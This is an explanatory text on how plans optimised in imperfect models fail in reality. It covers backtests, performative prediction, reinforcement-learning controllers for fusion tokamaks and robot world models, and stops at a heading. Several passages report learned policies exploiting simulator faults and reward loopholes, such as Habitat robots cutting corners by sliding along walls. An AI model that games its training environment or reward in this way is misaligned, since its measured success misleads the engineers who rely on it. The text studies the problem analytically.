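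The effect shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their own paper, calculate that with a separation of one standard deviation between the true values, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the planner finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. With three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the planner is right 98 per cent of the time. (The original paper had put the first disappointment at only 0.22, because of an error in the authors' simulation.)

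Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis. As in a Kalman filter, noisier estimates get less weight and so move further. If all the estimates are equally noisy and start from the same expectation, the adjustment lowers the value the planner expects from its chosen plan but doesn't change which plan it chooses. The adjustment can change the choice when the model has little data about the conditions some plans lead into, because those plans have the noisiest estimates and are the most likely to rank first by luck.

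Investment firms face the same problem with backtests, which simulate how a trading strategy would have done on past prices. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) worked out how easily a worthless strategy can show a good Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. With five years of data, an analyst who tries 45 independent variants can expect the best one to have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 in the backtest, even if every variant has a true ratio of zero. Testing the winner on data held back from the search does not fully solve this, because the test does not correct for how many variants the analyst tried, a number that Bailey and colleagues say analysts rarely report.

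Optimisation also pushes plans up against limits. The best three-day schedule for the reservoir filled it exactly to its limit of 95 million cubic metres. If inflow exceeded the forecast by 1 million cubic metres, the reservoir would go over that limit, whereas a schedule that filled it to only 85 million would leave enough room for the error.

### Policies that exploit faults in the simulator

A fault in a simulator is worse than random noise because it is there on every run, so a learning program can build a strategy on it. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) documented a case in Habitat, a simulator for robots that navigate indoors. A virtual robot that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it, whereas a real robot stops. Policies trained there learned to cut corners by sliding round obstacles, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest path a real robot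 could take.

To test how well success in simulation predicts success on a real robot, Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory in 3D, built a copy of it in Habitat and ran nine navigation models in both places. With the settings from a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between the two was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, so a higher score in the simulator was very weak evidence that a model would do better on the robot. After a few changes to the settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. The team chose the new settings because they agreed with the real results, so this figure is probably somewhat too high, just as the best of many backtests tends to overstate how well a strategy will perform.

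Learned simulators have their own faults. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists false images, loopholes in the reward, imaginary contacts and mistakes about when a task has ended. In Singh's audit, for example, the training recording contains no falls, and a separate network, trained only on recorded states, predicts whether the robot has fallen. A policy trained in such a simulator may well learn movements that would topple the robot without the simulator registering a fall.

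Singh trained policies inside 33 simulators and tested them in a separate physics model of the robot. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall or stand still. Singh also took the simulator its developers had released and trained 18 copies of it further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that made the robot walk. These results come from one robot on flat ground, with no tests on real hardware, but they show that a simulator can predict more accurately and still produce worse policies.

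### Systems that respond to being acted on

A plan that is best in a model can fail because people react to how the model is used. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists estimate their equations from how people behaved under past policies. But people's choices depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations that economists used to recommend it. For example, unemployment may have been low in the past when inflation was high. If a government raises inflation to lower unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the relationship can disappear.

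The same can happen at the dam. Its owner might estimate flood damage from fifty years of records and install a controller that prevents the small floods. People then build houses on the land that used to flood, and the next large flood does far more damage than the model predicts, even though the model's equations for the water are still correct.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that change what they predict. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a bridge, and drivers who see a long forecast take another route. Without any forecast the delay is 30 minutes, and each minute in the forecast removes half a minute:

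actual delay = 30 − 0.5 × forecast delay

The app first forecasts a 30-minute delay, and enough drivers avoid the bridge that the actual delay is 15 minutes. Its developers retrain it on this figure, and the next delay is 22.5 minutes, then 18.75, and so on towards 20, where the forecast matches the actual delay. If drivers react more strongly, so that each extra minute in the forecast shortens the actual delay by more than a minute, retraining never settles. A forecast of 30 minutes empties the bridge, the retrained app forecasts no delay, and all the drivers return.

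Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions on the measure of error, repeated retraining settles on one model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. That model need not be the best one available. For example, a forecast of 20 minutes is correct once drivers have seen it, but a different forecast might spread the traffic better.

A trading backtest usually leaves out the trader's own effect on prices. Suppose a strategy would have bought 100,000 shares at $10.00 in the morning and sold them at $10.05 in the afternoon, earning $5,000 in the backtest. Now suppose that every 10,000 shares bought raise the price by one cent, that this effect fades by the afternoon, and that every 10,000 shares sold lower the price by one cent. The trader then pays $10.05 per share on average, receives $10.00, and loses $5,000. The backtest misses this loss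 because its prices, though accurate, come from a day when this trader wasn't in the market.

### Would a better simulator solve the problem?

Some recent results suggest that simulators are improving. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates for several robot policies on three tasks. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for general object handling, but only 0.74 across all its tasks.

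The correlation between simulated and real success rates would be perfect even if every policy succeeded exactly half as often in reality as in simulation, so a high correlation doesn't show that the simulated rates are accurate. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also points out that the correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Success rates can hide differences in behaviour too. In one *X2Real* task, putting a spoon into a bowl, the policy succeeded in every real trial and in 80 per cent of the simulated ones, but in different ways. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven learned simulators reproduce how and when policies fail, and found substantial gaps throughout, so a developer who relied on them could fix the wrong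 weakness.

A deeper problem with using these correlations as evidence that a simulator is safe to train in is that researchers calculate them from existing policies. Training produces new policies and rewards them for any advantage the simulator offers, even one that doesn't exist in the real world. The survey of world models therefore suggests that a simulator that policies can exploit may still be useful for short-range comparisons, but is unsafe for training without supervision.

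Aljalbout and colleagues answer the reply differently, arguing that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can succeed if it is robust to the differences between simulation and reality. Engineers can encourage this robustness by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomization. The survey also cites experiments in which a model that was most accurate where rewards are high led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. In another experiment, choosing a simulator's physical parameters based on the control they produced worked better than choosing the most likely values.

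Feedback helps here, as it did with the leaking reservoir. If feedback reduces the factor a in the robot example from 1.1 to 0.9, the deviation stays within 10 millimetres instead of exceeding a metre, even though the model is no more accurate.

I find this the stronger argument for robots that can stumble and recover.

It is weaker where a single mistake can't be undone, as with the broken pump or an overflowing dam, and where the sensors don't detect the error in time.

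The models in the flood-plain, traffic and trading examples leave out how other people react, so adding physical detail or robustness to physical errors doesn't help much. Data on those reactions become available only once the system begins to act, so it makes sense to start with small actions. In the trading example, an order for 25,000 shares would earn 625 dollars, the most the strategy can make, and show the trader how far the price moves.

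## Training in a simulator and running on a real machine

Although policies learn to exploit a simulator's faults, engineers still train them there because real machines rarely allow enough practice. TCV, an experimental fusion machine in Lausanne, can sustain its plasma for three seconds at most and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). A policy trained on TCV itself would get about four attempts an hour, and only when no other research group wanted the machine. Engineers use several methods to prepare a simulator-trained policy for the real machine.

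### Fitting the simulator, or varying it

One method is to make the simulator more accurate through system identification. Engineers send known commands to the machine, record its response, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until it reproduces the recording. At the dam, this could mean opening the gate to 40 per cent, measuring the flow and correcting the simulator to match. This takes machine time, and engineers have to repeat it as parts wear.

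Tuning a simulator's parameters cannot make up for physics it lacks, such as the bending of a robot arm modelled as rigid. Researchers can instead train a neural network on the difference between simulated and measured motion, and add its output to the simulator's. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a drone simulator in which a network supplied the forces that the aerodynamic model missed at high speed. The network learns only from recorded flights, so its corrections may be wrong when a new policy flies differently.

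Domain randomization accepts that the simulator is inaccurate and varies it. At the start of each practice run, or episode, the training program draws new values for uncertain quantities such as friction, delay and sensor noise. If ξ stands for those values and p(ξ) for the distribution that the engineers chose, the objective is:

choose π to maximise the average of J(π, ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

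J is the expected total reward, as in the performance gap, but for a simulator with the values ξ. A policy with a high average J has to work in many versions of the simulator, which can make it cautious. Suppose a reservoir is 5 million cubic metres above its target. The policy commands the gate to release a fraction k of the excess, and the gate releases b times the commanded amount, so a share 1 − bk of the excess remains. If b is always 1 in the simulator, the best k is 1, which removes the whole excess in a day.

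If half of the simulated gates let out 50 per cent of the commanded amount and the other half let out 150 per cent, the k with the smallest average squared error is the average of b divided by the average of b², or 0.8. If the simulated gates let out either 10 or 190 per cent, the best k falls to 0.55. If the real gate is accurate, the first policy leaves 1 million cubic metres of excess after a day and the second leaves 2.2 million. Both policies let out too little through an accurate gate because k was chosen to limit overshooting on inaccurate ones.

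Engineers therefore have to choose ranges wide enough to include the real machine but no wider than necessary. Aljalbout and colleagues cite one method that widens the ranges as the policy succeeds and another that estimates them from real recordings. A policy that performs well on average can also fail in a few versions of the simulator. In adversarial training, engineers look for such weaknesses by training a second program to disturb the policy. But randomization prepares a policy only for changes in the quantities that engineers chose to vary, so varying the flow rate would not prepare the dam's policy for a gate that jams.

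### Using data from the machine

A policy can be less cautious if it adapts during operation. Suppose the dam's policy commands a release of 4 million cubic metres, and the volume falls by only 2 million after allowing for inflow. The gate is probably delivering half of what the policy commands, so the policy should command twice the release it wants. Rapid motor adaptation, a method for walking robots, works similarly. In simulation, where the true physical values are known, it trains a network to infer a compact description of the robot's dynamics, and the policy adjusts its actions to that description. But an adaptive policy must act before it has any evidence, and the evidence may be ambiguous. For example, an unmeasured stream into the reservoir would have the same effect on the volume as a weak gate.

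Researchers can also train on real and simulated data together. One scheme in the survey gives less weight to simulated experience where the simulator's output differs greatly from real measurements. The real data are recordings from the machine, usually made under earlier controllers, so they may contain few of the situations that a new policy creates.

Finally, training can continue on the machine itself. This fine-tuning lets the policy learn from real consequences, but each trial takes machine time, causes wear and may do damage because the effects of the actions are uncertain. The resulting policy also differs from the one the engineers tested.

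### What a tokamak controller has to do

Controlling fusion plasma is a demanding application of these methods. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel surrounded by magnetic coils. The coils confine a plasma, a gas of charged particles that can be hotter than the core of the Sun. If the plasma touches the wall, it loses heat and may damage the vessel, so a control system adjusts the coil voltages thousands of times a second.

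Physicists often want a plasma that is taller than it is wide, because it holds its heat better. But this shape is unstable. If the plasma moves slightly up or down, the displacement grows exponentially, like the error of the robot on top of a hill, unless the coils push the plasma back. The controller also has to maintain the electric current through the plasma and the shape of its boundary.

A conventional control system calculates the plasma's position and shape from magnetic measurements, because no sensor measures them directly. It then compares them with their targets and corrects each quantity through a separate feedback loop. Engineers also calculate a schedule of coil currents before each run (called a "shot"). This method works well on many machines, but designing and tuning the loops for a new plasma shape can take a long time.

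### The 2022 experiment on TCV

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, published an experiment in which a single neural network replaced these loops on TCV. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error to increase its total reward.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe the set-up in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. The network received 92 measurements (34 of magnetic flux, 38 of the magnetic field and 20 of coil currents) together with the desired plasma current, position and shape. It produced voltages for all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The reward at each step depended on how close the plasma came to the targets. For the boundary, the network received the maximum reward for an error of up to 5 millimetres and a tenth of the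 maximum at 5 centimetres.

The simulator, FGE, calculated the plasma's magnetic equilibrium and the currents in the surrounding conductors. During training, each simulated step of a ten-thousandth of a second took about two seconds to compute, so a one-second shot took around five hours. Even with 1,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training took days or weeks. The team used domain randomization, adding noise to the sensors and power supplies and drawing new values for the plasma's electrical resistivity, pressure and internal magnetic structure in each episode.

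Training used a second, larger network to estimate future reward, but only the small control network ran on TCV, where it no longer learned. It took over a plasma that the conventional system had created. DeepMind reports that its controllers produced several shapes of interest to physicists, including one close to the design for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction. They also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, which nobody had done on TCV before. The team used the same training method throughout but trained a new controller for each experiment.

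In the slides titled *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) says that "deployment mostly just worked", but that the team first had to upgrade the simulator and revise the reward several times.

### Better in the simulator, worse on the machine

In a 2023 follow-up, Tracey and colleagues tried to make the controllers more accurate. The original reward stopped increasing once the boundary error fell below 5 millimetres, so they introduced a stricter one that reached its maximum only at zero error. In simulations of holding one simple shape, this cut the average error over five training runs from 5.7 to 2.0 millimetres. The team then compared three controllers on TCV, with one shot each.

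| Controller | Boundary error in simulation (mm) | Boundary error on TCV (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| New training software, original reward | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| New training software, stricter reward | 1.8 | 8.6 |

The new software improved accuracy both in simulation and on the machine. The stricter reward then halved the error in simulation but raised it by almost a quarter on the machine. Some of this difference could be chance, because each controller was tested in only one shot. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity in that shot was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precisely tuned controller may have tolerated this less well. They conclude that reducing the simulated error further would help little in this task.

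A stricter reward helped more with the "snowflake", a shape that could spread the plasma's exhaust heat over more of the wall. Its two X-points, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, are close together. The average error in their position fell from 34.6 to 2.7 millimetres in simulation and from 36.6 to 17.4 on TCV. The TCV figures amount to a 52 per cent reduction, although the paper's text gives 59.7. The controller brought the X-points from 34 centimetres apart to the target of 6.7, but the plasma then oscillated up and down, and the controller lost it 0.58 seconds after taking over. The error figure covers only the time before the loss.

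The 2022 controllers had also tended to hold the plasma current slightly off target. The network responded only to the latest inputs and couldn't add up errors over time. When the team gave it the average error since the start as an extra input, the offset shrank considerably in simulation.

The team also cut the training time for a complicated shot from about 40 hours to 10 by dividing the shot into three sections and starting some copies of the simulator at the second or third. The simulated coil currents jumped to new values at the start of each section, so a policy might have learned to drive the coils too hard just before the jump. Other copies ran the whole shot, which discouraged this, and a test on TCV showed no sign of the problem.

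### DIII-D and conditions outside the training range

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) made the first use of reinforcement learning for magnetic control of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Their simulator, NSFsim, also models how heat moves through the plasma. The reward had three parts, for the boundary, the centre and the X-point, each with a score r between 0 and 1. A formula combined them so that the worst part counted most:

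reward = sum of r × e^(−5r), divided by the sum of e^(−5r)

If two parts score 1 and 0.2, their ordinary average is 0.6, but this formula gives 0.21. The policy therefore gains little by perfecting one part and neglecting another.

For the first controllers, the team varied the starting temperature at the plasma's centre from 1,000 to 5,000 electronvolts (about 12 to 58 million degrees) and at its edge from 10 to 300 electronvolts. They also varied the plasma's impurity level, shifted the initial coil currents by up to 100 amperes and added noise to every sensor. Training one controller took less than 24 hours on a small computer cluster.

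On the machine, the controller sent commands 4,000 times a second. It took over partway through a shot, often near the end, to avoid interfering with other experiments. After a half-second test, the team let it run for three seconds, although its training episodes had lasted one second at most. During this run they turned off the conventional system's fast vertical control, and the quality of control did not change.

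The controllers were less precise when the plasma was under higher pressure than in training. The simulated plasmas received no added heating, and they cooled during each episode. In the more strongly heated plasma of the three-second test, the controller kept the centre on target but supplied 15 per cent less total coil current, and the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Across the tests of these first controllers, the errors in shape and centre stayed below 2 centimetres at low pressure and grew as the pressure rose.

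For a second set of controllers, the team used measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them constant throughout each episode. On the machine, these controllers kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target and its centre within 1 centimetre, and their errors did not grow with pressure over the range tested. The two sets also differed in their reference shots and sensors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the profiles. Still, it suggests that wide ranges are not enough if engineers vary the wrong quantity or vary it in the wrong way. The X-point's vertical position was still wrong by about 4 centimetres, probably because the training did not control how the current was distributed near the plasma's edge.

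Each controller also worked with only one arrangement of the patch panel, which connects the coils to their power supplies. If operators rewire the panel for a different plasma shape, they need another controller.

### Vertical control on EXL-50U

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a new policy with a narrower task. It controls only the plasma's vertical position, through the voltage on one set of coils. In one series of 251 shots on EXL-50U, which belongs to the Chinese company ENN, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and 77 per cent of those disruptions began with a loss of vertical control.

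The team built its simulator from recordings of past shots and updated the equations every 10 milliseconds of simulated time. In a check against one of these shots, a conventional controller tended to lose control of the simulated plasma, although it had controlled the real one. The simulation matched the recording only after the team multiplied the position signal by 2.3 and added realistic noise. For another shot, the factor was 2.6. The team needed the real recordings to discover that such large corrections were necessary.

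In simulation, the team trained the policy on one shot and tested it against the conventional controller on another. The policy took 10 milliseconds to bring the error below 5 millimetres, compared with the controller's 77, and used about 32 per cent less voltage. But its total error, weighted towards the end of the test, was about twice as large. When the team added the accumulated error as an input, the total fell to less than half the conventional controller's, and the policy still used less voltage.

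On EXL-50U itself, the policy kept the plasma stable during its assigned time windows in more than ten shots. In the one shot that the paper describes in detail, the window lasted 0.2 seconds, and the conventional control system ran the machine before and after it. In seven selected shots, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as with the conventional controller, but the policy used less voltage. Ten windows are too few to show that such a policy would reduce disruptions, because a controller that lost the plasma in one window out of ten would still have a 35 per cent chance of completing ten without a loss.

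### Missing sensors and old shots

Magnetic sensors in a tokamak often break. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a DIII-D controller to work without some of them. In every training episode, each of 114 magnetic readings had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by its average value, and the network received no list of the missing ones. The target shape also changed every quarter of a second to one drawn from 120 shapes in past shots.

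In simulation, the controller held a shape not used in training with an average boundary error of 2 centimetres. At the extremes of the machine's range, the error was 3.5 to 5.2 centimetres. On DIII-D, it commanded the coils through two manoeuvres with changing shapes, which the team presents only as a qualitative demonstration. The set of missing sensors stayed the same throughout each training episode, and on the machine engineers specified the set before the shot. Training therefore did not include sensors failing while the controller was running.

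Some properties of a plasma, such as its rotation profile (how fast it rotates at each depth), are too poorly understood for a good physics simulator. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) instead used recordings of about 18,000 past DIII-D shots. They trained 25 neural networks to predict how the plasma would change, then used a different one as the simulator for each practice shot. This is a form of domain randomization in which the disagreement between the networks sets the range of variation. The team also added noise to the policy's inputs, increasing it until results in their test simulator began to get worse.

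The team compared 13 training methods in simulation and chose one whose error was 8 per cent lower than the next best. Methods with added penalties for straying from the data did worse, which the team attributes to excessive caution. However, the test simulator averaged the predictions of the same 25 networks, so the comparison may favour policies that suit those networks' errors. The team then ran the chosen policy on DIII-D and calls the results promising. The rotation profiles in the training data can only be calculated after a shot, so on DIII-D the policy had to use a fast estimate that was much noisier.

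### SPARC and the AI pilot

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a tokamak that should release more power from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (October 2025) announced a research partnership with the company. SPARC was not yet running at that time, so no learned controller had operated it.

The part already in use was TORAX, a simulator that DeepMind released in May 2024. It calculates how temperature, density and electric current change inside the plasma, which the earlier magnetic simulations did not cover in the same detail. CFS's staff use it every day as part of an advisory system to plan how they will run SPARC.

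The partners were also studying, in simulation, how a policy could move the exhaust heat along SPARC's wall so that no part gets too hot. They planned to develop an "AI pilot" that would control several aspects of the plasma in real time, and to use reinforcement learning to tune conventional controllers before each shot. Google has also invested in CFS, so its announcement is not an independent assessment of the work's progress.

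### Why tokamaks suit this method

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists five tokamaks on which researchers have demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning: TCV, DIII-D, EXL-50U, EAST and HL-3. Experimental tokamaks are unusually well suited to testing this method. A shot lasts seconds, and researchers can repeat it from nearly the same starting point after studying the recordings and changing the simulator. The conventional control system can create the plasma, hand control to the learned controller, and take it back at a set time. Physicists also understand the magnetic forces on a plasma well enough to simulate them from equations. Unlike a driver or a trader, a plasma doesn't change its behaviour in anticipation of what the controller will do.

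Tokamaks also have protection systems that can end a shot. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could define normal operation by the ranges randomized in training and treat anything outside them as a failure that triggers these systems. This would work only if the sensors could detect in time that the plasma had left those ranges and the plant could shut down safely. Losing control of the plasma can damage even today's machines. Xing and colleagues warn that vertical disruptions at high performance can threaten the structure of EXL-50U.

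A fusion power plant would also have to run for much longer than an experiment, with fewer sensors and coils because of the shielding around the plasma. Over these longer runs, slow changes that hardly matter in a one-second training episode could build up.

Most of the machine tests so far have started with a plasma already close to its target shape. Adishchev and colleagues trained a controller for an earlier phase on EAST, in which a small plasma has to grow, carry more current and form two X-points. They tested it only in simulation, on 1,024 different targets. It formed the desired type of plasma in 86 per cent of cases and still held it at the end in 58 per cent. For the highest range of plasma currents, it held the desired type at the end in 28 per cent of cases, though the team believes that some of those targets may be impossible without extra heating. The team intends the controller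 for designing shots in advance, where a failure wastes only computer time.

Few systems outside fusion meet all these conditions. Good equations describe the dam's water, but the controller can't end a storm when the reservoir leaves the range the controller was trained on, and nobody can repeat the same flood with a better policy.

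## Learned world models that choose actions

A learned world model is a neural network trained to predict what will happen next, given the present scene and an action. Physicists can write equations for the magnetic forces on a plasma, but researchers train world models for environments that lack usable equations, such as a crumpled scarf or a cluttered kitchen. A world model becomes part of an agent when another program uses its predictions to choose a robot's actions.

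### From prediction to action

The program needs a goal, often a photograph of the finished task, such as a cup standing on a plate. A network called an encoder turns the current camera picture into a long list of numbers, z, that summarises the scene. It turns the goal photograph into a similar list, z_g. The program then proposes a sequence of T actions, and the world model P predicts the summary of the scene after the last one. The score is the distance between this prediction and the goal:

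score = sum of the absolute differences between P(z, s, a(1), …, a(T)) and z_g

Here s is the arm's current position, and a lower score is better. As in model predictive control, the robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then the program plans again from a new picture.

The program can't try every sequence. An action for a robot arm may have seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper), so ten values for each would already give 10 million possible single actions. A common way to search is the cross-entropy method:

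1. Choose a mean and a spread for every number in the action sequence.
2. Draw several hundred sequences at random from normal distributions with these means and spreads.
3. Predict the outcome of each sequence with the world model and score it.
4. Keep the few sequences with the best scores.
5. Replace the means and spreads with those of the sequences kept.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then return the means as the plan.

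Suppose a gripper has to move 6 centimetres to the right. The first round might draw moves of −7, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 8 centimetres. The best three are 2, 4 and 8, with a mean of 4.7 and a spread of 2.5. The next round might draw 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The best three are now 5, 6 and 7, with a mean of 6 and a spread of 0.8.

### Practising inside the model

Researchers can also use a world model before an agent acts, to train a policy that then needs no search. The Dreamer agents work this way, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the fourth version. Its developers first trained a world model on videos and the accompanying actions, then added outputs for actions and rewards, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning on predicted experience. According to a later edition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the videos were 2,500 hours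 of people playing Minecraft. The policy first learned to imitate the players and then improved without any practice in the game.

A trained policy can act quickly because the slow predictions happened during training. But it has learned particular tasks, whereas a planner can take on a new one as soon as someone supplies a new goal photograph. Long training also gives a policy more chances to exploit faults in the model, as the virtual robots in Habitat did by sliding along walls. Dreamer 4's results come from a game, so they don't show that the method would work on a robot.

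### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, tested planning on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict a summary of the missing parts instead of their pixels. The paper argues that a summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, that a model generating pixels has to include.

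Internet videos contain no record of motor commands, so the team trained a second network to predict the effects of actions. The training data was just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset in which people operate a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the team used no labels for the task or for success. The network took the scene and the gripper's movement over a quarter of a second as input and learned to predict the encoder's summary of the next picture.

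The team then used the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, with one ordinary camera and no further training. The team compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a policy pretrained on more than a million robot recordings, and with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. It had trained both of these on Droid too. The table shows success rates over ten attempts at each task in the second laboratory.

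| | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Planning time per action | No search | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

In the first laboratory, V-JEPA 2 placed the box in 80 per cent of attempts. With only ten attempts per task, chance has a large effect on these figures. In both laboratories, for example, V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it, even though picking up the cup requires grasping it.

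The team also helped the model with the pick-and-place tasks by supplying three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program switched between them after fixed numbers of steps. The team also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The base of the arm was often out of the camera's view, which made it hard for the model to infer the direction of a commanded movement.

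To choose each action, V-JEPA 2 tested 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, making 8,000 predictions in 16 seconds, or one every 2 milliseconds on average. Cosmos took 4 minutes to make 800 predictions, or 0.3 seconds each. A pick-and-place attempt allowed up to 18 actions, so planning all of them would take nearly 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

Each action took 16 seconds and moved the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres, so its average speed was below 1 centimetre per second. A ball rolling at half a metre per second would travel 8 metres while the program planned one movement. In the same 16 seconds, the learned controller on the TCV tokamak would have sent 160,000 sets of commands. Planning this slowly rules out tasks in which the scene changes in the meantime, such as catching objects, keeping a robot balanced, or working safely beside a moving person.

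### Faster systems in 2026

In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the search. Their system, DreamZero, starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. For each instruction, it generates a short video of the task and the robot movements that match it, so the video acts as the plan. The Nvidia team trained the version for a two-armed robot on about 500 hours of recordings made by human operators.

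At first, DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to generate each batch of movements. The team reduced this to 0.15 seconds with newer processors, lower-precision arithmetic and a version of the model that generates its output in fewer steps. The robot carries out one batch, which lasts up to 1.6 seconds, while the model prepares the next. Camera pictures then replace the generated ones in the model's memory, so errors in one video don't carry over into the next. *Action Images* (2026), which also turns generated video into robot movements, has shown strong open-loop results but doesn't yet use new camera pictures to correct its movements.

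The team tested DreamZero on real robots in places and with objects that were not in the training data, and gave credit for partly finished tasks. On familiar kinds of task, DreamZero made 62.2 per cent of the possible progress on average with a two-armed robot, against 27.4 per cent for the best competing policy. On ten new kinds of task, such as untying shoelaces, it made 39.5 per cent, against 16.3 per cent. On a Franka arm, DreamZero made 49 per cent of the possible progress on 20 new tasks but completed only 9 of 40 attempts, while the best competitor completed 5.

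Other teams kept the search but reduced the computation their world models needed. *DexLatentWorld* (Mohan, Huang and Potamias, 2026) represents a scene as points in space and each action as 32 numbers that have roughly the same meaning for human and robot hands. In simulated kitchens, after extra training on recordings of unrelated play, the system succeeded in 90 per cent of reaching tasks, 92 per cent of grasping tasks and 60 per cent of placing tasks. On a real arm, with no extra training and a hand that was not in the training data, it succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts, with rates from 70 per cent for lifting a cup to 100 per cent for pushing a tissue box. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, so these figures don't measure the gap between simulated and real performance.

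*Back on Track* (2026) uses an ordinary policy to choose actions and a small world model to correct them when a monitor triggers a correction. The model can predict 256 possible futures, each 16 steps long, in 44 milliseconds, and a complete planning cycle takes 108 milliseconds. On real hardware, the corrected system succeeded more often than the policy alone and took 20 per cent fewer steps.

The search method also affects performance and planning time. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), a search that builds a tree of possible paths did better than the cross-entropy method on simulated tasks with a lot of contact, in about a sixth of the time. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) reports a median decision time of 0.075 seconds for cross-entropy search, but a maximum of 15.6 seconds. Those timings were measured on a computer without a robot, but a robot using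 such a planner would still need a fallback action for when the search runs long.

### Errors over longer periods

Small prediction errors build up in world models too. Mohan and colleagues' model predicts five future moments directly from the starting scene, without using one prediction as input for the next, but its errors still grow over time. On recordings not used in training, the average error for moving parts of an object rose from 8.5 millimetres after 0.2 seconds to 18.1 millimetres after one second. The errors for hands were smaller, at 4.6 and 10.9 millimetres, probably because an object's path depends on exactly how the hand touches it.

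*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far ahead such predictions remain useful for choosing actions. When predicting five steps, the models reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away. The tasks took an expert 16 to 53 steps. The researchers then used a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's encoder, to control a simulated robot in 16 tasks.

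| How the planner worked | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Predicted 5 steps, with no new observations | 23% |
| Predicted 30 steps, with no new observations and six times the computation | 36% |
| Predicted 5 steps, with a new observation after each action | 30% |
| Predicted 30 steps, with new observations and the same computation | 47% |
| Predicted 30 steps, with new observations and six times the computation | 52% |
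| Predicted 5 steps, with new observations and intermediate goals from an expert | 76% |

Better predictions alone would not let the planner reach distant targets reliably. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, but still let the planner look only five steps ahead. Its success rate fell from 92 per cent for targets five steps ahead to 41 per cent for targets 20 steps ahead. The planner chooses actions that bring the scene closer to the target, but a gripper may first have to move away from its destination to get round an object. A network 81 times larger made more accurate predictions but did not extend the planner's useful range.

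The intermediate goals helped most, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot doing a new task wouldn't have. The closed-loop results are also all from simulation. For real robots, Alrasheed and colleagues analysed only existing recordings. In those recordings, V-JEPA 2's action model favoured the recorded action when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance when the target was ten steps ahead.

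### Wrong physics and overrated actions

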